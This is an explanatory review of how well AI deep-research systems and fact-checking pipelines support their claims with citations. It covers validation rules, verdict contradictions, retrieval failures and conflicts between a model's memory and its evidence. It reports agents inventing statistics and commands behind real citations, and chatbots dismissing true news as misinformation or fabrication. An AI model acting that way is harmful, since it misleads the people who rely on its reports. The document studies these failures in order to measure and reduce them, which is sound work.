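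The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, some of them because the report cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for quality, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

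Some errors passed through several agents unchanged. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included a commitment by the US Space Force to put tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the links, so its own work passed the test.

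In another run, the researcher made up commands for scheduling Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator kept the citation but reduced the commands to a vague sentence about scheduled limits, which made the invention harder to notice.

### Two changes that raised citation recall

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English questions. One replaced the researcher's notes, which the orchestrator had been given, with the original extracts from the pages those notes cited. The other added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

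| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Page extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points, but the standard errors are three to four points, so chance could account for part of the gain. Quality stayed the same, so there is no sign that the system improved its score by cutting useful content, as the editor EFEC did.

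After the change to the instructions, the orchestrator's share of the traced errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. A developer who fixes the orchestrator will still have to fix the errors that come from the researcher.

To check the automatic test, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71). The test matched the final human label on 76% of the sentences, and it found the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences.

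About one label in four is in dispute, so small differences between agents mean little. The gap between 3.8% and 70.8% is too large for the disputed labels to explain. The sample came only from AI-Q, so it doesn't show how well the test works on the other two systems.

### Why published rates differ

In the AI-Q results, the rate of support depends heavily on how it is defined. The same reports scored 64.5% on citation recall and 87.6% on citation precision. *DREAM* (2026) compares tests of deep research systems and finds that they differ widely in terminology, scope and methods.

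Take an invented report with ten sentences that need a citation:

- Five have one citation that fully supports them.
- One has two citations that each support half of it.
- One has a citation that supports only part of it.
- One has a citation that doesn't support it at all.
- Two have no citation.

Common ways of scoring give very different results:

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Sentences with full support, out of all ten | 6/10 = 60% |
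| Sentences with full support, out of those with a citation | 6/8 = 75% |
| Citations whose page fully supports the sentence alone | 5/9 = 56% |
| Citations whose page supports at least part of the sentence | 8/9 = 89% |
| Reports with no unsupported sentence | 0/1 = 0% |

Hirsch and colleagues calculate recall as in the first row, and Onweller and colleagues' test resembles the third. Vectara's leaderboard and the broadcasters' audit evaluate whole texts, as in the last row. Du and colleagues leave out uncited statements, but their model can split a sentence and match each half with its own page, which would help with the sentence whose two sources each support half of it. ReportBench, another benchmark, checks uncited statements separately by searching the web, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

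Even "full support" can mean different things. Under the instructions that Hirsch and colleagues adapted for their judge, a statement is fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it. Onweller and colleagues' judge fails a sentence if its facts are missing from the page or the judge is uncertain.

The choice of judge can also change a score by 25 points. *DRACO* had three models grade the same reports from Perplexity's best system. The system's overall score was 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Weighting every criterion equally also raises that system's citation score from 64.6% to 75.1%.

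These studies differ too much to show whether citations have improved since 2025. OpenAI Deep Research's 78.0% and GPT-5.4's 47.7% come from different products, questions, rules and judges. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a range of 40% to 80% from an earlier test called DeepTRACE, but that range doesn't show whether citations have improved either.

### A test that could settle the question

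In a better test, researchers would give current systems the same questions and save every page the systems open, so that later changes to the web couldn't affect the result. They would then draw a random sample of sentences, including those without citations. Two experts in the subject would judge each sentence as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported, without seeing an automatic verdict, and a third would settle disagreements. Publishing the separate judgements would let others calculate recall, precision and other scores.

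Experts should get a chance to reconsider their labels. For *DeepFact* (2026), experts reviewed labels that automatic checkers had disputed with evidence. After several rounds, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%, and the paper concludes that experts are better at auditing labels than at assigning them once. The project's own checker, which reads the whole report for context before it searches, reached 83.4% on the finished benchmark. Researchers could use a similar checker to test more reports once they had measured its mistakes on the human-labelled sample.

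The same experts could record whether each claim is true and whether its source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. Rasheed and colleagues suggest also measuring whether a report shows conflicting evidence and how much effort an audit takes.

Researchers would need roughly 900 sentences per system to estimate a support rate of about 70% to within three percentage points, or more if mistakes cluster in certain reports. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes per sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, two judgements per sentence would take 300 hours and cost $10,500. Doctors or lawyers would charge more, and reading full web pages would take longer than reading an agent's notes, but a company that sells a deep research product could afford the work.

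## When a checker's verdict contradicts its own reasoning

A checker can find the right passage, explain it correctly and still return the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the Wikipedia sentence describing the holiday as a tribute to exactly those contributions. The checker marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

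A program compared this verdict with the checker's notes on the passages. The checker had not marked any passage "supports", so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information", but the correct verdict was "refuted".

A developer who saw only the final answer would probably blame the search and add more searches, which couldn't have helped here. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore saved the evidence and the checker's full reply for every claim, to distinguish missing evidence from evidence the system had but misused.

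### Wrong verdicts with complete evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from its deliberately harder successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The checker was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, which received at most eight passages per claim. They had already used all these claims while developing the system, so its scores may not carry over to new claims.

They ran every claim against a small store of evidence and a full one. The small stores held only evidence picked by human annotators: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search would find the right passages there, so the remaining errors had to come from later steps. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large collection of archived web pages.

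With the small stores, a single search gave the checker all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of these claims wrong, and the evidence was complete for 56 of them.

In 33 of the 56 cases, the system abstained on a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The checker chose to abstain in 15 of these, and the program overruled the checker's verdict in the other 18.

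The checker's own abstentions often reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators'. It had a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film but did not accept this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, which is defensible because a film can be both. The annotators treated four AVeriTeC claims as refuted because they came from satirical or invented news stories, while the checker objected that the passages did not address the event itself. It also failed to divide one count by another to check a percentage. Claude suggested these explanations and nobody validated them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

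### Four validation rules

The checker in this system fills in a form. Besides the verdict, it records whether each passage supports or refutes the claim and how confident it is, which passages it cites, how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a justification. The program then applies four validation rules:

1. *Stance alignment.* A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the checker marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
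2. *Coverage.* For "supported", the checker must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. *Conflict declaration.* If the checker marked passages in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". That verdict in turn needs passages on both sides.
4. *Attribution review.* If a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced" and the verdict is "supported" or "refuted", a second call to the model checks whether the cited passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when.

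A verdict that breaks a rule becomes an abstention. The rules can't replace it with a better verdict, even when the rest of the form points to one. They changed 24 of the 293 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
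| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Labor Day claim is in the last column, because "supported" and "not enough information" are both wrong.

Nearly all the decline was on AVeriTeC, where the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. That is one point below the score for always answering "refuted", though the system's balanced accuracy was much higher (57.6% against 25%). FEVER gained one correct verdict and FEVER 2.0 stayed the same.

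### Why the attribution rule did most of the harm

The attribution review ran on 15 claims and blocked the verdict on ten of them. Seven of the ten blocked verdicts were right.

The review runs when a claim contains a word from a list of reporting words, but in two of the seven cases the claim didn't report anyone's statement. One was about the first coronavirus case that Milwaukee County "had declared" by March 11, 2020. The checker had refuted it from a passage giving no confirmed cases on that date, and the review rejected the refutation. The other claim, about Nigeria, was "35% of revenue goes to states", and the program treated "states" as a verb.

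The review also sets too high a standard for refuting an attributed statement, because it requires a passage that explicitly denies the statement. If a satirical site invents a quotation, the supposed speaker may never deny it, so the review blocks a verdict based on the quotation's satirical origin.

Both faults look fixable. A model could decide whether a claim attributes a statement to someone, and the review could accept a satirical origin as evidence. The other three rules together corrected four verdicts and made three wrong, so this experiment is evidence against one badly designed rule more than against validation. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the rules either, because a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict before and after validation. Without that record, the checker would have looked overcautious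 on AVeriTeC.

They also suggest that the program could repair contradictions like the Labor Day one by taking the verdict from the passage judgements when the verdict field disagrees with them. Five of the 33 abstentions followed this pattern, and the repair would have corrected all five. In each, the checker reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported". Two of the claims contained a negation, such as "incapable of", which may have led the checker to mix up agreeing with the passage and agreeing with the claim.

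The five cases can't show what errors the repair would introduce, because all 33 claims have a firm label. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the same repair could turn a correct abstention into a wrong verdict.

### Ten checkers with the same evidence

A larger test gives a better idea of that cost. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open models identical passages for all 293 claims. They used an earlier version of the instructions, without the attribution review. The table shows how often each model's final verdict was an abstention on the 215 claims with a "supported" or "refuted" label, and how the rules changed its number of correct verdicts on all 293:

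| Checker | Abstentions, of 215 | Of these, caused by a rule | Correct verdicts gained or lost through the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 8 | −5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 5 | +3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 21 | −15 |
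| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 3 | 0 |

The models abstained on 8% to 38% of the claims, and the smallest model abstained least. At least seven of the ten models abstained on the same 26 claims, so a vote would not have settled those. Nobody checked whether the passages were complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

How many verdicts a rule overturns depends on how reliably the model fills in the field the rule checks. Muse Glimmer often entered "supported" with a low coverage figure, and the coverage rule alone overturned 15 of its verdicts. The same rule never fired in the main experiment with Qwen 3.5 9B.

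Eight of the ten models produced reversed verdicts like the Labor Day one, 27 in all. The passage judgements were right in 19 of these cases, including all 14 from the three Qwen models. For the other five models, they were right in only 5 of 13 cases, so taking the verdict from the passage judgements would have produced more wrong verdicts than right ones. A developer should test this repair on labelled claims with the intended checker before relying on it.

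### Contradictions in other models

None of the ten models is a frontier model, but a stronger one has made the same kind of mistake on logic puzzles. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 chains of true-or-false operations. On chains of seven operations it made 31 errors, and in all 31 every reasoning step was correct and only the declared answer was wrong. When the researchers showed Claude the same reasoning in a new conversation and asked for the result of the last step, it answered correctly all 31 times.

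This suggests that a fact-check stage could also fix the problem by having a separate model call derive the verdict from the reasoning. But the problem may be specific to certain models and tasks. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors on chains of that length, and Claude made few on longer ones.

Contradictions also account for only a minority of wrong verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models used as judges, used a program to infer the verdict each written explanation implied. When a judge disagreed with the human label, its explanation matched its wrong verdict 65.8% of the time and implied the human label only 17% to 18% of the time. A program that compares reasoning with verdicts will therefore miss most errors.

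*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) has an example of a consistent error on a claim from AVeriTeC. The claim correctly gives October 26, 2020 as the date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The checker's explanation gives the date as September 26, which appears nowhere in the evidence, and the verdict of "refuted" follows from that error.

Asking a checker for its verdict before its explanation can make the two agree more often, but this agreement may mean little, because a model that has already committed to a verdict can write an explanation to fit it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two open judges, with 3 and 20 billion parameters, on medical and scientific answers. Putting the verdict first made verdicts and explanations more consistent in seven of eight settings, but gave the highest accuracy in only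 five.

### Correct verdicts with different reasoning

A checker can also reach the right verdict through reasoning that differs from an expert's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) studied 84 false health claims that cite a real scientific paper but misrepresent it. Professional reviewers had explained what was wrong with each claim. Three models read the full paper, judged the claim three times and explained their verdicts.

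Ghafoor and colleagues took explanations with the right verdict, "incorrect", and had GPT-5 divide them into lines of reasoning, each about one fallacy. They then compared each line with the reviewers' reasoning. A line that differed could still pass if it was faithful to the paper, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

| Model | Verdicts of "incorrect" | Lines of reasoning that matched the reviewers' | Lines that matched or passed |
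|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 19.0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 11.9% | 87% |

Most of the reasoning behind correct verdicts was therefore acceptable even though it differed from the experts'. The pass rates may be too high, because one author, who knew which model had written each line, rechecked the lines that had first seemed unfaithful to the paper. The recheck raised the share counted as faithful by 12 to 31 percentage points. Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have had a perfect score for verdicts.

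Claude's low score for verdicts doesn't show that it reasoned badly about the claims it got wrong. Ghafoor and colleagues analysed the reasoning behind correct verdicts only, so they could not have found a case like Labor Day, where good reasoning came with a wrong verdict. Finding such cases would require examining the explanations in which Claude accepted a false claim.

### Different verdicts from the same request

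Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs for every claim in that setting, including the ones it got wrong. Other checkers are less stable. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their single-search system twice on the small stores, with settings meant to remove randomness. The requests for all 293 claims were identical in both runs, but the checker changed its verdict on 20 of them. Seven right answers became wrong and four wrong ones became right, so comparing the totals would show only three fewer right answers.

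In a second pair of runs, on the full stores, 32 verdicts changed. The server's reuse of stored calculations may have contributed. Far fewer verdicts changed when one loaded copy of the model handled all the requests, but the researchers didn't isolate the reason.

Stronger models also change their verdicts between runs, at least when they choose the better of two answers, which is a different task from fact-checking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each, also with randomness turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

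With Gemini, the changes mostly cancelled out and left the ranking of the best systems intact. That doesn't help a reader who depends on the verdict on one claim. Running a checker several times would at least show which verdicts are unstable. Repeated runs also matter for research, because a new method that scores two or three points higher in a single run may not be any better.

### When the evidence is harder to find

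With the full stores, the accuracy of the single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Here is what Pavlíček and colleagues found for the wrong answers on claims with annotated evidence:

| What happened to the evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but part of it didn't reach the checker | 2 | 3 |
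| The checker had all of it | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed before giving a valid verdict | 4 | 2 |
| Total wrong answers | 62 | 90 |

So when evidence is easy to find, most errors come from misusing it, and when it isn't, most errors occur alongside missing evidence. For AVeriTeC, the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. With the small stores, the checker received the annotators' own answers. With the full stores, the researchers recorded whether it had received a passage from every page the annotators cited. That passage may not contain the relevant sentence, and a page the annotators didn't cite may support the verdict just as well. The checker was right on 23 of the 60 claims for which at least one cited page was missing from the store.

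The table also leaves out the 65 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims labelled "not enough information", which account for almost all of the loss on Wikipedia. The system was right on 49 of them with the small stores and on 14 with the full ones. The small stores had no passages on the subjects of 39 of these claims, so it was easy to abstain. Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the checker usually gave a firm verdict after reading them. It may have mistaken related material for proof, which would be another misuse of evidence, or it may have found evidence that the annotators overlooked. Nobody reviewed these verdicts.

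### What extra searching added

Pavlíček and colleagues tried three ways of searching the full stores further for evidence that the first search missed. In one, the model decides whether the evidence is enough and, if not, searches for a missing fact. In another, it writes at most three questions at the start and follows up on those still unanswered. The third is an agent that chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

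| Method, on the full stores | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | About 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| One search, run again | About 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Search again if needed | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| List of questions | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The agent scored the same as a repeat of the single search on both Wikipedia sets, but made eight to nine times as many model calls. Its four-point lead over the repeat on AVeriTeC is too small to trust because the set has only 100 claims. The agent also gave the checker complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did (89 against 115).

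Pavlíček and colleagues then compared the agent with the single search on 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims. The agent was 1.5 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1, so a large benefit on such claims is unlikely. Searching again only when needed looked slightly better in a rerun with one loaded copy of the model, where it corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. Even that gain of one to four points recovers little of the accuracy the system lost with the full stores.

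A 9-billion-parameter model planned all these searches, and a stronger one may plan better. The stores were also closed collections, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent could find on the open web.

### A stronger checker with good and bad evidence

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested a much stronger checker, Claude Opus 4.8, and changed only the evidence it received. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a collection of social media posts about the climate.

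| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages from up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. The 49-point gap between poor and good evidence on AVeriTeC strongly supports this, although a keyword search that supplies three passages is weak retrieval. The second search added six correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and lost two on ClimateCheck. The model used it on only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims, so it apparently treated poor passages as sufficient for many of the others.

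Oddly, the model did much worse with some evidence than with none. It may have judged many of these public claims from its training data when it had no passages, and abstained when its passages were unhelpful. Most such abstentions would count as errors here, and the published figures don't separate them from false verdicts.

Even with the annotators' evidence, Claude got eight of the 63 AVeriTeC claims wrong. A few of those errors may be mistakes in the labels. When Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors made by various systems, both models classified 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

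A developer can run the same comparison on a few hundred labelled claims. If accuracy rises sharply when the checker gets the annotators' evidence, the search needs improvement. If accuracy barely changes, the developer can read the saved replies to see whether the checker misread the passages, whether it entered the wrong verdict, or whether a validation rule discarded a correct one.

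## When the evidence contradicts the model's memory or other evidence

A language model's memory, as researchers call what it learned in training, includes information about many of the claims it checks. This memory can help, as it did when Claude Opus 4.8 judged AVeriTeC claims without evidence. But it can also conflict with the pages a search returns, and the checker then has to choose which to rely on.

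The height of the Eiffel Tower shows how this can go wrong:

| What the model remembers | What the search returns | Result of following the page | Result of trusting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 metres | Great Towers, with 324 | Wrong | Right |
| 324 metres, from before March 2022 | Reuters, with 330 | Right | Wrong |
| Either figure | Both pages | No answer | Depends on when the model was trained |

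Which rule does better depends on how often memory and pages are right. Suppose a claim is simply true or false, memory is right on a share *m* of claims, pages are right on a share *g*, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and:

*chance that the page is right = g(1 − m) ÷ [g(1 − m) + m(1 − g)]*

If the model's memory is right 80% of the time and web pages are right 95% of the time, the page is right in 83% of disagreements. For news, where memory might be right only 20% of the time, that rises to 99%. For a settled fact that the model knows well but the web often gets wrong, it falls to 17% if memory is right 95% of the time and pages 80%. So always following the page, or always trusting memory, can work well for some claims and badly for others.

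### Altered pages in ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models can tell these cases apart. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a page that gave the answer. Six models answered from memory and then with the page. The researchers had changed the answer in some of the pages, with changes ranging from slight to absurd.

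| Model | Followed a wrong page when memory was right | Followed a right page when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

These models are old, but two of the patterns are still useful. A model was more likely to follow the page when it was less sure of its own answer and when the page's figure was closer to that answer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, while the original page gave 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered page, but answered 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg.

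Implausibility therefore helps a checker reject absurd errors but not believable ones. The two heights of the Eiffel Tower differ by less than 2%, a smaller change than any Wu and colleagues made to a dose or a record.

### PAVE and the verdict before the evidence

A checker's final verdict doesn't show whether the evidence changed its mind. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test called PAVE that records the model's belief first:

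1. The model judges each claim several times without evidence. If it gives the same verdict every time, it counts as confident, and otherwise as uncertain.
2. The researchers compare the verdict with the claim's label.
3. If the model was right, it gets false evidence, which GPT-4o produced by altering the true evidence. If the model was wrong, it gets the true evidence.

The claims came from three fact-checking collections. A separate set had 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after every model's training and that the models had judged wrongly from memory. Here the models got true evidence. These rates follow from the shares of right and wrong verdicts that Sun and colleagues published:

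| Model | Right without evidence | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict with true evidence | Accepted true recent events with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 70.2% | 43.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 55.0% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 53.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 51.0% | 31.8% | 88.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.7% | 61.6% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
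| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 39.8% | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 30.7% | 33.7% | 97.3% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini were clearly more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate without evidence, but false evidence overturned about half of its correct verdicts, so a developer who chose a checker by that accuracy would have chosen badly. Size seems to help within a family, since Llama 3 70B did far better than the 8B version. Mistral's figures are hard to interpret because it scored far below chance on a two-label test.

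Scores in the last column are easy to misread, because every claim there is true and a model that accepted anything would score 100%. Llama 3 8B came close to 100%, and it was also the model most often misled by false evidence. Gemini rejected almost three quarters of the true events even though it was given the evidence.

The low correction rates may be partly due to models keeping their initial verdicts despite good evidence. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67% of the wrong verdicts it was uncertain about but only 41% of those it was confident about. However, the claims a model gets wrong are likely to include the hardest ones, some of which have wrong labels or inconclusive evidence. The main test had no label for abstaining, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored good evidence from one that found the evidence too weak.

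Sun and colleagues also tried to choose between memory and evidence automatically. Their method asks for the verdict several times with the evidence and several times without it. Each time, it records *p*, the probability that the model gives to "true". If H is the entropy, which is highest when *p* is 50%, then:

*instability = H(average p) − average H(p)*

The program uses the verdict from memory if it is more stable than the evidence-based verdict by a set margin, and otherwise uses the evidence-based verdict. Two runs that give 90% and 10% have an instability of 0.53. A model that is always unsure counts as perfectly stable, because two runs that both give 50% have an instability of zero.

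This method's accuracy, averaged over true and false evidence, was between 57% and 63% for the six models tested. It was the most accurate method for four of them, but guessing would score about 50%. How steadily a model holds a belief is evidently a weak guide to whether the belief is right.

### Judging against a reference the model disbelieves

Sometimes a checker should ignore its memory. If the task is to check whether Great Towers supports the sentence "The tower is 324 metres tall", the answer is yes, whatever the tower's real height. The same goes for a model that grades answers against a reference answer.

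In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this grading task. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and asked the models to grade two answers, one matching the new reference and one matching the old. In the random version, the replacement was another answer of the same type, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football. In the plausible version, the reference might name another goalkeeper.

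These are the results on science questions, which gave most models the most trouble:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
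| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%, and one that graded purely from memory would score close to zero. The models most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference they were given. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that matched the judge's memory, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted their memory.

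More detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better. But the two models trained to reason did much better than the others, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A developer can therefore largely avoid this failure by choosing the right model as the judge.

In ClashEval, it was sensible for a model to reject an implausible page, but this is a mistake for a checker that judges only whether the page supports a claim. A developer therefore has to decide whether the checker is judging support or truth before deciding how much weight to give the model's memory.

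### True events that the model has never heard of

A model can wrongly deny events that happened after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, attributed the confusion to things like "social media misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. Wired used the free default versions, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff.

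A model may reject evidence that contradicts its memory. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early version of Gemini 3, which had data only through 2024 and no web access, that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it insisted that they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date once it could look up current information.

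These are anecdotes, but they show why the problem is hard. Real news from after a model's cutoff and a convincing forgery both contradict the model's memory, so making a checker more suspicious of false pages can also make it reject true ones.

Models also seem to lean towards "false" when they have to judge claims without evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to label claims true or false without evidence. On claims from one Wikipedia-based collection, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 91% of the false ones but only 34% of the true ones. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 82% when it received the evidence. The claims weren't about recent events, so the bias may affect any unfamiliar claim.

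A search that finds nothing can have the same effect. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026), a checker with access to evidence treated the absence of reports as proof that an event hadn't happened. Another checker labeled a real video fake based on the false premise that February 29, 2024 didn't exist. A checker should abstain when it finds no reports of a story that is only minutes old or too minor for the news.

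Tests of this weakness need claims that models can't already judge correctly from memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) finds that models can often judge a claim from memory even when its fact-check was published after their training cutoff, because the claim concerns an older event or policy. PAVE avoids this by using only recent claims that the models got wrong without evidence.

### Detecting outdated knowledge

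A checker would be safer if it could identify which of its memorized facts are likely to be out of date. A model's confidence doesn't reveal this, because it can be as high for a former office-holder as for a current one. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 names Tom Wolf, who had already left office.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activations of each of six small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) to predict whether the answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff. The 3,511 questions covered heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners, with dated histories from the database Wikidata. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

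A model can't have stored a change that happened after its training, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change. It isn't clear what those signs are. The best method that needed no access to the model simply used how often a fact had changed before:

*chance of a change = 1 − e^(−changes per year × years since the cutoff)*

If a team replaced its coach once every two years on average, the chance of a change within three years of the cutoff is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. This formula scored 0.71 on questions with some recorded history, compared with 0.91 for the probe. It is no better than chance for facts with no recorded change, and it would be nearly useless for a tower's height, which rarely changes.

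Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that could look up only 20% of its answers. The probe found 63% of the outdated answers, the formula 49%, and a measure of the model's uncertainty 45%. Every lookup returned the right answer, so the simulation tested only the choice of what to look up. Outside developers can't read the activations of a closed commercial model, but they can use the formula, or flag claims about prices, records and office-holders so that the page usually overrides the model's memory.

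### Fast-changing facts and misleading pages

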